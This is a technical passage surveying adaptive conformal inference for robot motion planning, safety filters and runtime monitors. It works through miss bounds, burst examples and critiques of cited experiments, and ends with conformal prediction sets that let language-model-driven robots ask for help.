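As before, M_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. The step size γ sets how fast the level moves. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a hit raises the level by 0.0005 and a miss lowers it by 0.0095. A lower level gives a larger disc. One miss cancels 19 hits, so the level stays steady on average when one step in 20 is a miss.

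If the level falls below 0, the region is the whole plane, which always covers. If it rises above 1, the region is empty and always misses. The bound follows from these two conventions and a sum:

1. The level never falls below −γ. A miss can happen only if δ_t is at least 0, and it lowers the level by γ(1−δ), which is less than γ.
2. Adding up the updates from step 1 to step T gives δ_{T+1} = δ_1 + γ(Tδ − (M_1 + … + M_T)).
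3. Solving for the number of misses and using δ_{T+1} ≥ −γ gives

M_1 + … + M_T = Tδ + (δ_1 − δ_{T+1})/γ ≤ Tδ + δ_1/γ + 1.

Dividing by T shows that the share of missed steps exceeds δ by at most (δ_1 + γ)/(Tγ), which shrinks to zero as T grows. The same argument with the upper limit 1+γ gives a lower bound, so the share converges to δ.

This proof doesn't use a probability distribution, so the bound holds even if pedestrians react to the robot or deliberately try to confuse it. None of the guarantees based on recorded episodes has this property.

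Gibbs and Candès combine the upper and lower bounds into a single two-sided one. For δ = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and T = 100, it puts the share of misses within 96 percentage points of 5%, which excludes no possible value. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point takes 9,600 steps, or 16 minutes at ten steps per second. They argue that nobody can improve the bound much without assumptions about how well the starting level fits the data.

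### Bursts of misses

The upper bound alone is more informative. With the same values and a starting level of 0.05, an episode of 100 steps has at most 100 × 0.05 + 0.05/0.01 + 1 = 11 missed steps.

Six of these misses can come in a row at the start of the episode. Five misses lower the level from 0.05 to 0.0025, so the sixth disc is still finite and can also miss. A sixth miss lowers the level to −0.007, and the region becomes infinite. It stays infinite from step 7 to step 20, while 14 hits bring the level back to zero. The discs can then miss again at steps 21, 41, 61 and 81, which makes ten misses in all. Since the level can't quite reach −γ, ten is the true maximum for these values.

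A larger step size shortens the burst. The table's values hold when δ = 0.05, the starting level is 0.05, and there are enough past errors to keep the disc finite until the level drops below zero.

| Step size γ | Missed steps the bound allows in 100 | Possible misses in a row from step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 68 | 66 |
| 0.005 | 16 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 1 |

The table no longer applies if the robot carries its level over from earlier operation. Suppose everyone in the square stands still to watch a street performer, and the robot predicts their positions exactly for 1,900 steps. Every step is a hit, so the level climbs from 0.05 to 1.00, and the radius is zero because all past errors are zero. Then the show ends and people walk off in directions the robot did not predict. The next 100 discs all miss, because most past errors are still zero. The miss rate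 over the 2,000 steps is exactly 5%, but all the misses fall in the 100 steps when people were moving. Keeping only the latest 30 errors would shorten this run of misses to 24 steps at best.

Misses can also be spread evenly. If one step in every 20 is a miss, the level falls by 0.0095 at each miss and returns to its old value after the next 19 hits. The long-run average meets its target, but every 100-step episode contains five misses, as in the random-offset example.

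### Infinite and empty regions

An infinite region counts as covering the true position, but no path can avoid it. In the burst above, the planner has no solution from step 7 to step 20, right after six failed forecasts in a row. The robot then needs another rule, such as braking, and ACI does not guarantee that braking is safe.

The region becomes infinite sooner when there are few past errors. With 30 errors, a finite radius requires a level of at least 1/31, or about 0.032, so at γ = 0.01 two misses in a row make the region infinite.

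A method can achieve exactly 95% long-run coverage without any forecast. If it repeatedly outputs 19 infinite regions followed by an empty one, exactly 5% of the steps are misses. ACI comes close to this when its step size is very large. With γ = 30, a hit raises the level by 1.5 and a miss lowers it by 28.5, so at least 18 of every 20 regions are infinite. Yet the bound on misses over 100 steps drops to six. The bound always improves with a larger step size, so an engineer can't use it to choose one. Gibbs and Candès chose γ = 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable while still adapting to the shifts in their data.

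### The planner of Dixit and colleagues

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses ACI in a replanning controller. The controller works like the one Lindemann and colleagues built on recorded episodes and uses the same margin of L × radius, but it computes the radii from the errors seen so far in the current run. One motive is that pedestrians may stop when a robot comes too close, so their behavior no longer follows the distribution in the recorded episodes.

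They set out to achieve per-step safety:

P(c(x_t, Y_t) ≥ 0) ≥ 1−δ for every t.

As before, c is negative when the robot is too close. This aim is already weaker than safety throughout an episode, and their theorem establishes something weaker still:

(1/T) × [P(c(x_1, Y_1) ≥ 0) + … + P(c(x_T, Y_T) ≥ 0)] ≥ 1 − δ − (δ_1 + γ)/(Tγ).

As in the earlier proof, the robot is safe at every step where the one-step-ahead disc covers, and the ACI bound limits the average number of steps at which it misses. With δ = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and 100 steps, the average probability of safety is at least 89%. Even a 95% average would allow a robot to come too close during the first five steps of every episode and never again. That robot would fail the per-step requirement at those steps and violate the safety property in every episode.

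The theorem assumes that the planner finds a solution at every step, which it cannot do when the region is infinite. Dixit and colleagues point out that a physical obstacle can accelerate only by a limited amount in one step, so the forecast error has some maximum R_max. They cap the radius at that value. The cap restores coverage only if R_max is correct, and a planner in a crowd may still find no path around discs of that size.

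In practice, implementations keep the level between 0 and 1. This interferes with the proof, which has to sum every change in the level in full. If a miss would take the level from 0.0025 to −0.007 but the program stops it at 0, the sum leaves out most of that decrease, and later misses can come sooner than the bound allows.

When the robot forecasts several steps ahead, it can't compute the error until the predicted time arrives. The planner therefore sets the radius for a six-step forecast from the errors of six-step forecasts made at least six steps earlier. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that the old errors may be distributed differently from the new ones. Their theorem uses only the one-step discs, whose errors are known at the next step.

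The planner was tested in simulations of a drone avoiding a thrown frisbee. The drone replanned 20 times a second and looked ten steps ahead. The tests compared adaptive conformal inference with two other ways of estimating forecast uncertainty: a bootstrap, which resamples past errors, and an extended Kalman filter, which treats the errors as normally distributed. There were 1,000 simulations at each failure level.

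| Method | δ | Runs in which the planner was feasible | Frisbee avoided in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | 0.025 | 83.8% | 99.2% |
| Bootstrap | 0.025 | 87.4% | 100% |
| Kalman filter | 0.025 | 97.1% | 100% |
| ACI | 0.05 | 80.9% | 100% |
| Bootstrap | 0.05 | 90.3% | 100% |
| Kalman filter | 0.05 | 97.6% | 100% |

Dixit and colleagues emphasise that ACI let the drone fly closer to the frisbee, with an average minimum distance 55% to 64% of that with the Kalman filter. But the success rate leaves out runs in which the planner was infeasible, and ACI had the most such runs. If these count as failures, ACI succeeded in 83% of runs at δ = 0.025 and 81% at δ = 0.05, against 97% and 98% for the Kalman filter.

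They attribute the infeasible runs to sudden changes in region size when the step size is too large, and they suggest using backup controllers when no plan exists. In this experiment, the planner ran several step sizes from 0.0008 to 0.13 in parallel, weighted them by their recent performance, and used only the last 30 measurements. A finite radius at δ = 0.025 needs at least 39 errors, so the planner probably relied on the cap or on the largest recent error.

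### Safe steps and safe runs

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same regions for a robot that is unsure of its own position. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) represents this uncertainty as a probability for each state the robot might be in. The planner simulates many possible futures, and a "shield" removes any action that could lead into an unsafe area within the next three steps. The unsafe area is the pedestrians' predicted positions, enlarged by the ACI radius and a safety distance of half a grid cell.

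The paper guarantees that the long-run average probability of keeping the safety distance is at least 95% as the number of steps goes to infinity, but each of the robot's runs ends when it reaches its destination. With the paper's step size of 0.0008, the bound allows 68 missed steps in the first 100.

That step size also makes the level almost irrelevant in short runs. Each radius is computed from the last 30 errors, and at a level of 0.05 the rank rule selects the largest of them. Starting from that level, the rule would need about 360 hits in a row to select the second largest error, or 24 misses in a row to make the radius infinite. Until the level moves that far, the method uses the largest recent error and adapts only because old errors drop out of the window.

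Sheng and colleagues tested the planner on a grid, using recorded movements of real pedestrians from three data sets, with 35 to 200 pedestrians and 100 runs per setting. The robot kept its safety distance 95.1% to 98.8% of the time with ACI, 93.1% to 96.9% with a shield that ignored forecast errors, and 87.2% to 94.4% without a shield. They conclude that the planner met its safety requirement.

The results look very different when counted by complete runs. In the most crowded data set, with 160 pedestrians, the robot stayed at least 0.5 grid cells from pedestrians 96.3% of the time. But its closest approach in a run averaged 0.28 grid cells, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with this mean and standard deviation, implies that the robot came too close in at least six runs out of ten. The actual share was probably higher.

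### Is this good enough for safety?

Cleaveland and colleagues reject ACI for safety-critical use partly because its guarantees are "only asymptotic". That description is slightly unfair, since the bound holds for every T, but over an episode of 100 steps the bound still permits long bursts of misses. The street performer example shows that the objection is sound for any requirement that a single violation breaks.

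The argument for using ACI is strongest when no other guarantee applies. A fixed radius calibrated on quiet weekdays has no valid guarantee on a market day, and it stays too small however often it misses. ACI enlarges the radius after the first few misses. Misses can also trigger a different action. In a case study in *When World Models Lie* (2026), growing prediction errors made the controller switch to a safety fallback earlier, which avoided a collision. That method also uses recorded episodes to cap its regions.

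Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, build such a switch into a safety filter. It has the same parts as the filters that Tabbara and colleagues certified, a neural network that estimates safety and a learned safe policy that can take over, but it works out its margin for error during the run:

1. Before each action, estimate the safety value that the action will lead to.
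2. After the action, compute a better estimate from the new camera image. The score is the amount by which the first estimate was too high, or zero if it was not.
3. Compute the ranked score q_t from all past scores at the current ACI level.
4. Let the nominal controller act only if its estimated value exceeds q_t by a small margin, with an adjustment for how the network discounts the future. Otherwise the safe policy acts.

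After many misses, q_t becomes infinite and the safe policy takes over, so an infinite region still leads to a definite action, unlike in a planner that is left without a path. However, Huriot and colleagues do not certify that the safe policy is safe, only that it is the safest policy according to the same learned network.

After many hits, the level rises above 1 and the filter sets q_t to zero. This avoids forced misses, and the upper bound on the share of misses still holds. But the level then has no upper limit, so a long run of hits can be followed by a longer run of misses than a limit would allow.

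Huriot and colleagues call their result a "soft" safety guarantee. In the long run, the nominal controller's actions lead to a learned safety value below the chosen margin in at most a fraction δ of steps. They state that the filter does not prevent individual violations. In their view, a violation need not end in failure, because the learned value is an approximation and the car may still recover. Early violations also provide the feedback that makes the filter more cautious.

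They also say that at least 1−δ of the steps under the nominal controller are safe in this sense, which does not follow. In one of their experiments with δ = 0.2, the safe policy drove for 424 of 1,000 steps and the nominal controller drove for the other 576. If 20% of all steps are violations, those 200 violations could all occur under the nominal controller, where they would make up 35% of its steps. An operator makes the same mistake by reading a runtime monitor's joint guarantee as the probability that a "safe" verdict is right.

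In that experiment, a simulated car had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles, using only camera images. Each method ran 25 times for 1,000 steps.

| Method | Unsafe steps per run | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Filter with a fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACI filter, δ = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACI filter, δ = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
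| ACI filter, δ = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

ACI reduced the number of unsafe steps by a factor of up to seven compared with a fixed threshold, while using the safe policy about as often. At δ = 0.1, 2% of the steps were unsafe, well below the 10% target. But the lowest safety value in a run was still negative on average, so a typical run entered states that the network rated as unsafe. Both kinds of filter also prevented the car from reaching most of its goals.

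In a simpler task, a car moved at constant speed and could only steer. The network had learned from undisturbed driving, and the simulation then varied the speed and steering at random to test unfamiliar conditions. Over 16 runs of about 600 steps, the ACI filter averaged 2.4 unsafe steps per run, and the fixed threshold averaged 3.4. Without disturbances, the averages were 0.0 and 1.2.

Adapting the threshold does not always improve safety. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) compares several filters for an existing cruise controller on 180 episodes. A filter with a fixed threshold kept 144 episodes safe, ACI with δ = 0.10 and γ = 0.01 kept 143 safe, and the paper's own adaptive filter kept 161 safe. ACI coverage over 50-step windows averaged 90.0% before step 100 and 86.8% afterwards, so about one episode in five was unsafe even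 though coverage was close to the 90% target. The paper claims no closed-loop guarantee for any of the filters.

The count of misses also ignores their size, so a pedestrian one centimetre outside the disc counts the same as one two metres outside it. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) therefore replaces the miss indicator in ACI with a loss that also reflects the physical consequences of the violation. That makes the average more relevant to safety, but it can still be low when a single violation is severe.

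### When the feedback arrives late

ACI assumes that the robot learns whether a region contained the true outcome before it sets the next level, but a robot that plans ten steps ahead finds out only ten steps later. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses an update with a delay of τ steps, in which the result of the forecast for step t changes the level only at step t+τ.

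With a delay of ten steps, the level at step 11 depends on the level and the outcome at step 1, the level at step 21 on those at step 11, and so on. Step 2 starts a separate chain through steps 12 and 22. The method thus consists of ten interleaved copies of ACI, none of which responds to the misses of the others. The ACI bound applies to each copy, so the total number of misses is at most

Tδ + τ(δ_1/γ + 1).

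With δ = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and a delay of ten steps, adaptive conformal inference guarantees at most 5 + 10 × 6 = 65 misses in a 100-step episode. The delay means running ten copies of the update, and each copy can miss six times before its region becomes infinite, so the first 60 steps can all be misses. Without the delay, at most the first six steps can all be misses. In both cases, the share of misses still converges to δ in the long run.

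Whether late feedback is useful depends on how long errors stay correlated. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the memory of the error process, which is the time it takes the correlation between errors to fall to about 0.37. If consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.95, the memory is 19.5 steps, and errors ten steps apart still have a correlation of 0.60. If consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.6, errors ten steps apart are almost uncorrelated. In their simulations, the ratio of delay to memory explained the quality of the regions well when the errors themselves were correlated, but less well when only their variance changed over time or when the process switched between regimes.

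They also extend a result by Gibbs and Candès about single steps, which is closer to the per-step safety that Dixit and colleagues wanted. It assumes a stationary process with hidden states, where each state has an ideal level at which the miss probability is exactly δ. Let D be the average change in this ideal level over the delay, and K a limit on how steeply the miss probability rises with the level. K is at least 1. Then

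average of (miss probability − δ)² ≤ K(1+γ)D/γ + Kγ/2.

Even if the ideal level never changes (D = 0), the bound with K = 1 and γ = 0.01 is 0.005, which allows a typical deviation of up to seven percentage points around a target of 5%. If the ideal level changes by 0.001 on average, the best step size is about 0.045, and the bound allows a typical deviation of 21 points. Real deviations may be much smaller, but the bound does not certify 95% coverage at any given step.

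### One trajectory without online updates

When a system's dependence on its past fades over time, a single long recording can replace many separate episodes. In *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction*, Lee and Matni (2024) assume that the system settles into a stable distribution and that states far apart in time are nearly independent (mixing). Their method chooses the smallest region that missed in at most a fraction δ of the recorded steps, and they prove that its true miss probability is at most δ plus an extra term.

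The extra term comes from a division of the recording that appears only in the proof. They split T recorded steps into n groups of m steps, with the steps in each group n apart. If n is large enough, the steps in a group behave almost like independent draws. With probability at least 1−η over the recording, the extra term is at most

√( log( n / (η − Tβ(n)) ) / m ),

where β(n) measures how much dependence remains after n steps. Wide spacing reduces the dependence, but leaves fewer steps in each group.

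Suppose the dependence shrinks by 10% per step, so β(n) = 0.9^n, and η = 0.05. With 10,000 recorded steps, the best choice of n gives an extra term of about 32 percentage points. With a million steps, or 28 hours at ten steps per second, it falls to about four points. For systems that do not settle down, Lee and Matni prove a second version of the guarantee, whose extra term may not vanish however long the recording is.

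The guarantee also covers only one later step that is either drawn from the stable distribution or taken some time after the recording. A union bound over a 100-step episode multiplies the extra term by 100, so a 95% guarantee for the whole episode would require billions of recorded steps.

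## Can a method adapt online and still cover the whole episode?

A radius calibrated on recorded episodes covers every step of most episodes, but it doesn't change when forecasts in the current episode are poor. ACI adapts during the episode but allows bursts of misses. Several recent methods are designed to combine both strengths, but only one of them guarantees an episode without a miss.

### Widening the adaptive regions

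Trajectory-level coverage can hide failures in one group, such as children, who move erratically. Often the robot can't tell who belongs to the group, which rules out calibrating it separately. Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia (2024), in *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories*, give drunk pedestrians at night as an example and propose a method that adapts to each pedestrian's errors as the episode unfolds. For the robot's discs, it works as follows:

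1. Train the predictor and fix the settings of ACI.
2. Run ACI from the start in each of the n calibration episodes, as if the episode were happening live. This gives a radius q_t for every step, next to the actual error R_t.
3. Score each episode by the largest amount by which an error exceeded its radius, S = max over t of max(0, R_t − q_t).
4. Let Q be the ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest score. In the new episode, run ACI in the same way, but use a disc of radius q_t + Q at each step.

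If the ACI discs miss at three steps of a recording, by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 metres, the score of that recording is 0.4 metres. A recording without a miss has a score of zero. The theorem states that, if the new episode is exchangeable with the calibration episodes,

P(R_t ≤ q_t + Q for every t from 1 to T) ≥ 1−δ.

The proof is the same as for the maximum score. The new episode has no miss exactly when its score is at most Q. ACI computes its radii from the episode's own past errors, so each score is the same function of its episode's trajectory, and the scores are exchangeable. ACI alone can't give this guarantee because it enlarges a disc only after a miss. Q is computed in advance from how far ACI's discs fall short over whole recorded episodes, and it is added to the radii from the first step.

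The symmetry holds only if the ACI update in the new episode keeps counting misses of the original disc, with radius q_t. If it counted misses of the wider disc, it would count fewer than in the recordings, and the new score would no longer be comparable with the old ones.

The proof uses no property of ACI, so the theorem holds for any rule that computes regions from the episode's past. Zhou and colleagues also try a variant of another online method, conformal PID. The theorem still holds if the ACI level is kept between 0 and 1, although this restriction interferes with ACI's own bound.

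They point out that the widened regions also keep ACI's long-run average guarantee, and write that the share of misses still converges to δ. But widening removes misses, so the share may settle below δ, and the correct statement is "at most δ". The long-run guarantee matters if an episode runs longer than the recordings, because Q provides no trajectory-level coverage beyond step T.

The final calibration needs at least 19 episodes at δ = 0.05, as with any method that uses a single score per episode, but choosing the step size γ needs data too. Zhou and colleagues choose the γ that gives the narrowest regions on half of the calibration episodes and compute Q on the other half. They also describe a version that uses all the episodes for both purposes and lowers δ to compensate. With 18 candidate step sizes, the milder of their two corrections needs about 180 episodes before Q is finite, so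 splitting is better when episodes are scarce.

### What adaptation gains for erratic pedestrians

In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues measure the shortfall as a fraction of the region's current width, so an erratic trajectory, whose ACI regions are already wide, gets a larger margin than a calm one. They simulated trajectories of 100 steps, in which the noise grew over time and one trajectory in ten had ten times the noise variance. No method received labels identifying these trajectories. The target was 90% trajectory-level coverage, and they used 500 of the 2,000 trajectories for calibration.

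| Method | Average width (maximum 2) | Coverage, all | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 2.00 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Largest scaled error | 0.31 | 90.3% | 99.6% | 6.0% |
| Widened ACI | 0.16 | 89.9% | 92.6% | 65.6% |

The union bound needs 999 calibration trajectories, more than are available here, so its regions span the whole range of the data. Calibrating on the largest scaled error meets the target almost entirely by covering the ordinary trajectories. Widened ACI covers two thirds of the erratic ones with regions about half as wide, but the theorem doesn't guarantee coverage for erratic pedestrians as a group.

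The advantage takes time to develop. With episodes of 5 steps, widened ACI covered only 13.6% of the erratic trajectories, and its regions were no narrower than those of the largest scaled error. It covered 24.9% of them with 15 steps and 54.8% with 50. The advantage also depends on how the noise changes during the episode. When the noise level was constant over the 100 steps, widened ACI covered 27.3% of the erratic trajectories. Growing noise probably helps because small early errors reveal an erratic trajectory before the large ones occur.

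Zhou and colleagues report the same ranking for simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, with extra noise in one in ten pedestrians. All of these regions are for one-step-ahead forecasts, the kind that the safety proof for a replanning robot uses.

### Capping the adaptive regions

*When World Models Lie* combines ACI with recorded episodes in the opposite direction, using the recordings to limit how large the regions can become. It considers a robot arm that relies on a world model, a neural network that predicts how an action will change a compressed description of the camera images. The error e_t is the distance between the predicted description and the one computed from the next image. A safety filter searches a ball around the prediction for the state with the lowest estimated safety, and a safe policy takes over if that estimate is too low.

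If ACI returned an infinite radius, the search would include states that could never occur. The method therefore uses the radius min(q_t, q_max), where the cap q_max comes from two quantiles. The first is computed within each calibration episode and is the error that only a share δ_ep of its steps exceed. The second is computed across these per-episode values and gives q_max, so that a new episode's value is at most q_max with probability 1 − δ_cal. At the start of a run, when there are no past errors, the radius equals the cap.

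The theorem bounds the share of missed steps. For a new episode exchangeable with the recordings,

P( (M_1 + … + M_T)/T ≤ δ + δ_ep + r_T ) ≥ 1 − δ_cal, where r_T = (max(δ, 1−δ) + γ)/(Tγ).

A step is a miss when its error e_t exceeds q_t or q_max. ACI limits the share of steps with e_t > q_t to δ + r_T in every run. The calibration limits the share with e_t > q_max to δ_ep in all but a fraction δ_cal of episodes. Adding the two bounds gives the theorem.

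In the paper's simulated manipulation task, δ = 0.2, γ = 0.05, δ_ep = 0.1 and δ_cal = 0.05, so the bound on the share of misses is 0.3 + 17/T. For an episode of 20 steps the bound is 115%, which is uninformative because the share can't exceed 100%. It falls to 47% for 100 steps and 32% for 1,000. The one-sided ACI bound from the previous section is tighter and allows 25 + 10 = 35 misses in 100 steps.

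With δ, δ_ep and δ_cal all set to 0.05 and γ to 0.01, the theorem's formula gives 106% for the robot in the square over 100 steps. The one-sided bound gives at most 11 + 5 = 16 missed steps per episode in 95% of episodes. The 19 recordings needed for the cap could also have supported a much stronger guarantee, no misses in 95% of episodes, with each recording's largest error as the score. Letting ACI shrink the radius below the resulting value makes the regions smaller but gives up that guarantee.

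The experiments count failures rather than misses, so they don't test the theorem. On hardware, the arm replayed recorded motions of throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, with 20 failing and 20 successful replays in each of three conditions. When the world model received camera images ten steps late, the capped method rescued twice as many failing runs as the best competing filter. In simulation, the capped method had the fewest failures when conditions matched the training data. When conditions changed, a filter that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe failed less often than the capped method, but it frequently stalled before finishing the task. The capped method provides no formal safety guarantee, according to the paper.

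### Counting severity as well as frequency

*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* does not use recorded episodes for calibration. A learned model predicts the safety margin after the next action, and the nonconformity score is the absolute error of that prediction. The controller may choose only actions whose predicted margin is at least the current ACI threshold, so a violation requires a miss. Each violation has a cost c_t between 0 and 1, and a step without a violation has cost 0. The update becomes

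δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − M_t(1 + βc_t)),

where β sets how strongly severity counts. With β = 0 this is ordinary ACI. The paper proves that, in the long run, the share of steps with a violation is at most δ and the average cost is at most δ/β.

For a short episode, the same update also gives a bound. A miss can happen only while the level is at least zero, so the losses M_t(1 + βc_t) before the last miss add up to at most Tδ + δ_1/γ. With δ and δ_1 at 0.05, γ = 0.01 and 100 steps, this bound is 10, so there are at most 11 misses including the last, as with ordinary ACI. If β = 100, the costs of the earlier misses add up to at most 0.1, and the last miss can add at most 1.

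The guarantee therefore allows one worst-case violation per episode, but not two. After such a violation, the level falls to −0.96 and needs about 1,900 hits to climb back to zero. At ten steps per second, the controller would apply its largest margin for more than three minutes. The proof assumes that the controller always finds a permitted action, and the paper suggests using a recovery policy such as emergency braking to ensure this.

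One of the paper's tests is a version of MountainCar, a standard control problem with a car in a valley. The car had to stay within speed and position limits, while the objective rewarded going fast. Each run had 10,000 steps, and β was 100.

| Method | δ | Steps with a violation | Average cost | Task objective, × 1,000 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ACI | 0.10 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
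| Cost-aware ACI | 0.10 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Ordinary ACI | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware ACI | 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.00007 | −1.88 |

At equal δ, the comparison the paper emphasises, the cost-aware update substantially reduces violations and costs. But ordinary ACI with δ = 0.01 does better than cost-aware ACI with δ = 0.10 on all three measures. In this test, which used one random seed, lowering the target miss rate δ in ordinary ACI would have been enough to get the improvement. The cost-aware version still has a bound on cost that ordinary ACI lacks, and its measured average cost of 0.00079 is below the limit of δ/β = 0.001.

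### Adaptive monitors for temporal-logic properties

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, apply ACI to the robustness score of a temporal-logic property. At each step, their monitor predicts the next five steps and computes the predicted robustness ρ̂_t. It raises an alarm if ρ̂_t is below C_t, an ACI threshold computed from the gaps between predicted and true robustness earlier in the same run. According to their theorem, if ρ̂_t > C_t at every step, then

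(1/T) × [P(property holds at step 1) + … + P(property holds at step T)] ≥ 1 − δ − (δ + γ)/(Tγ).

With their settings of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 0.9 − 21/T, which is 69% for 100 steps and negative for 23 steps or fewer.

The guarantee for monitors calibrated on recorded episodes averages over all runs, so it may not hold among the runs without an alarm. ACI's bound on misses holds in every run, including those without an alarm, where every violated window is a miss.

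The delay in the feedback is a bigger problem. The true robustness of a five-step window becomes known five steps later, and the algorithm then compares the old gap with the current threshold instead of the one it used for that forecast. The theorem therefore doesn't quite describe the alarms. An update that compares each gap with its own threshold would satisfy the bound for delayed feedback, but that bound allows 10 + 5 × 21 = 115 misses in 100 steps, which is no limit at all. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, it allows 35 misses.

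Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated model racing car in a hallway and on a race car among other vehicles, in conditions that differed from the training data. They also retrained the trajectory predictor on stretches where its errors had been large. In the table, recall is the share of violations that the monitor flagged, and precision is the share of alarms that were justified.

| Condition | Recall / precision, fixed threshold | Recall / precision, ACI | Recall / precision, ACI and retraining |
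|---|---|---|---|
| Five distance-sensor beams missing | 56% / 85% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
| Noisy distance sensor | 90% / 79% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |
| Five other vehicles instead of one | 90% / 67% | 97% / 54% | 98% / 59% |

With the missing beams, ACI alone detected no more violations than a fixed threshold, and all the improvement came from retraining. Retraining needs data from the new conditions, so the monitor depends on recorded data, though its formal guarantee does not.

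### When the new episode comes from another distribution

The table gives the guarantees for 100 steps with δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01. The other settings are the same as in the robot examples above, and the monitor uses the corrected update.

| Method | Calibration episodes | New episode like the recordings | New episode from another distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened ACI | 19, and more to choose γ | No miss in 95% of episodes | At most 11 missed steps |
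| Capped ACI | 19 | At most 16 missed steps in 95% of episodes | No limit |
| Cost-aware ACI | None | At most 11 violations with a total cost of 1.1 | The same |
| Adaptive monitor | None | At most 35 missed windows | The same |

Widened ACI's trajectory-level guarantee weakens gradually as the test distribution moves away from the calibration distribution. If the total variation distance between them is ε, coverage is at least 1 − δ − ε. Zhou and colleagues tested this by raising the share of erratic trajectories from 10% in calibration to 50% in the test set, a distance of at most 0.4. With a 90% target, coverage could therefore have dropped to 50%. The method based on the largest scaled error covered 53.0% of trajectories, close to this worst case, and widened ACI covered 79.5%. With 90% erratic trajectories, coverage fell to 15.2% and 69.2%, respectively. Widened ACI's regions had become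 three times as wide at that point, while the other method's had barely changed.

If the distance exceeds 1 − δ, only ACI's own bound still holds, and it holds because the widened disc always contains the ACI disc. Capping the disc removes this last guarantee, because a capped disc can be smaller than the ACI disc. For example, if the floor is slippery and every error exceeds q_max, every step is a miss, however far ACI raises q_t. The filter itself can also cause the shift, because its recovery actions may be missing from the calibration episodes, as *When World Models Lie* acknowledges.

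Lin and colleagues could not correct for a known amount of shift, as Zhao and colleagues do, because the estimated total variation distance between their calibration and test scores exceeded their δ of 0.1 in every setting they tested. For a robot in such conditions, the recordings no longer support any episode-level claim at that δ, and these methods can guarantee only average coverage over time.

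## What changes when each step is a decision by a robot or language-model agent?

The regions so far surround a quantity, such as a position or a safety margin, but household robots and language-model agents (programs in which a language model decides what to do next) often choose from a short list of options. Conformal prediction then produces a set of options. The nonconformity score is one minus the model's confidence in the correct option, so the calibrated set contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. The agent acts if the set contains exactly one option and asks for help otherwise.

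*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this rule to robots that plan with a language model. In one example, a robot has to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and its probabilities for the five letters serve as the confidences. If q is 0.7, the cut-off is 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, the set contains both and the robot asks for help.

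The guarantee assumes a helper who is always right. If the set contains the right option, the helper picks it (or, in the case of E, supplies the missing action). The task therefore fails only when the set misses the right option, which has a probability of at most δ. Some of these failures are worse than others. If the set is empty or holds several wrong options, the helper stops the robot, but if it holds a single wrong option, the robot carries it out unsupervised.

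A mission with ten such decisions succeeds only if the right option is in the set all ten times, so 95% coverage per decision guarantees only 50% for the mission. Agents that report a confidence number instead of a set have the same problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which confidence is accurate at each step but wrong about the whole run. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a gate that decides at each step whether a small model should hand over to a larger one. The gate's calibration makes its confidence accurate on average but does not bound the probability of a wrong hand-over.

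### Calibrating a whole plan

Ren and colleagues score each recorded plan by the lowest confidence the model gave to the correct option at any step. One minus that confidence is the largest step score in the plan, so the proof for the maximum score applies. The cut-off is the same at every step, so the robot can build each prediction set when it reaches that step, without seeing later steps in advance.

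The robot's choices also affect what it sees next, so the proof uses calibration plans that record the situations that arise when every earlier choice was correct. A new task has a corresponding sequence of situations, and with probability at least 1−δ, the sets contain the right option in all of them. When they do, the robot takes the right action in the first situation, with or without help, and so arrives in the second. The same holds at each later step, so the real run follows the sequence to the end. If a set misses the right option, the robot may leave the sequence and the guarantee no longer describes its situation, but that run already counts as a failure.

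When a task has several acceptable options, such as bringing either of two soft drinks, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable option the model is most confident in. The helper has to choose that option too, because another acceptable choice could lead to a sequence that was not included in the calibration. The robot therefore lists the options from highest to lowest confidence and asks the helper to pick the first acceptable one.

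They tested the method on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. The target was 75%, and they ran each method 50 times.

| Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a request | Trials with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Sets by total confidence | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
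| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

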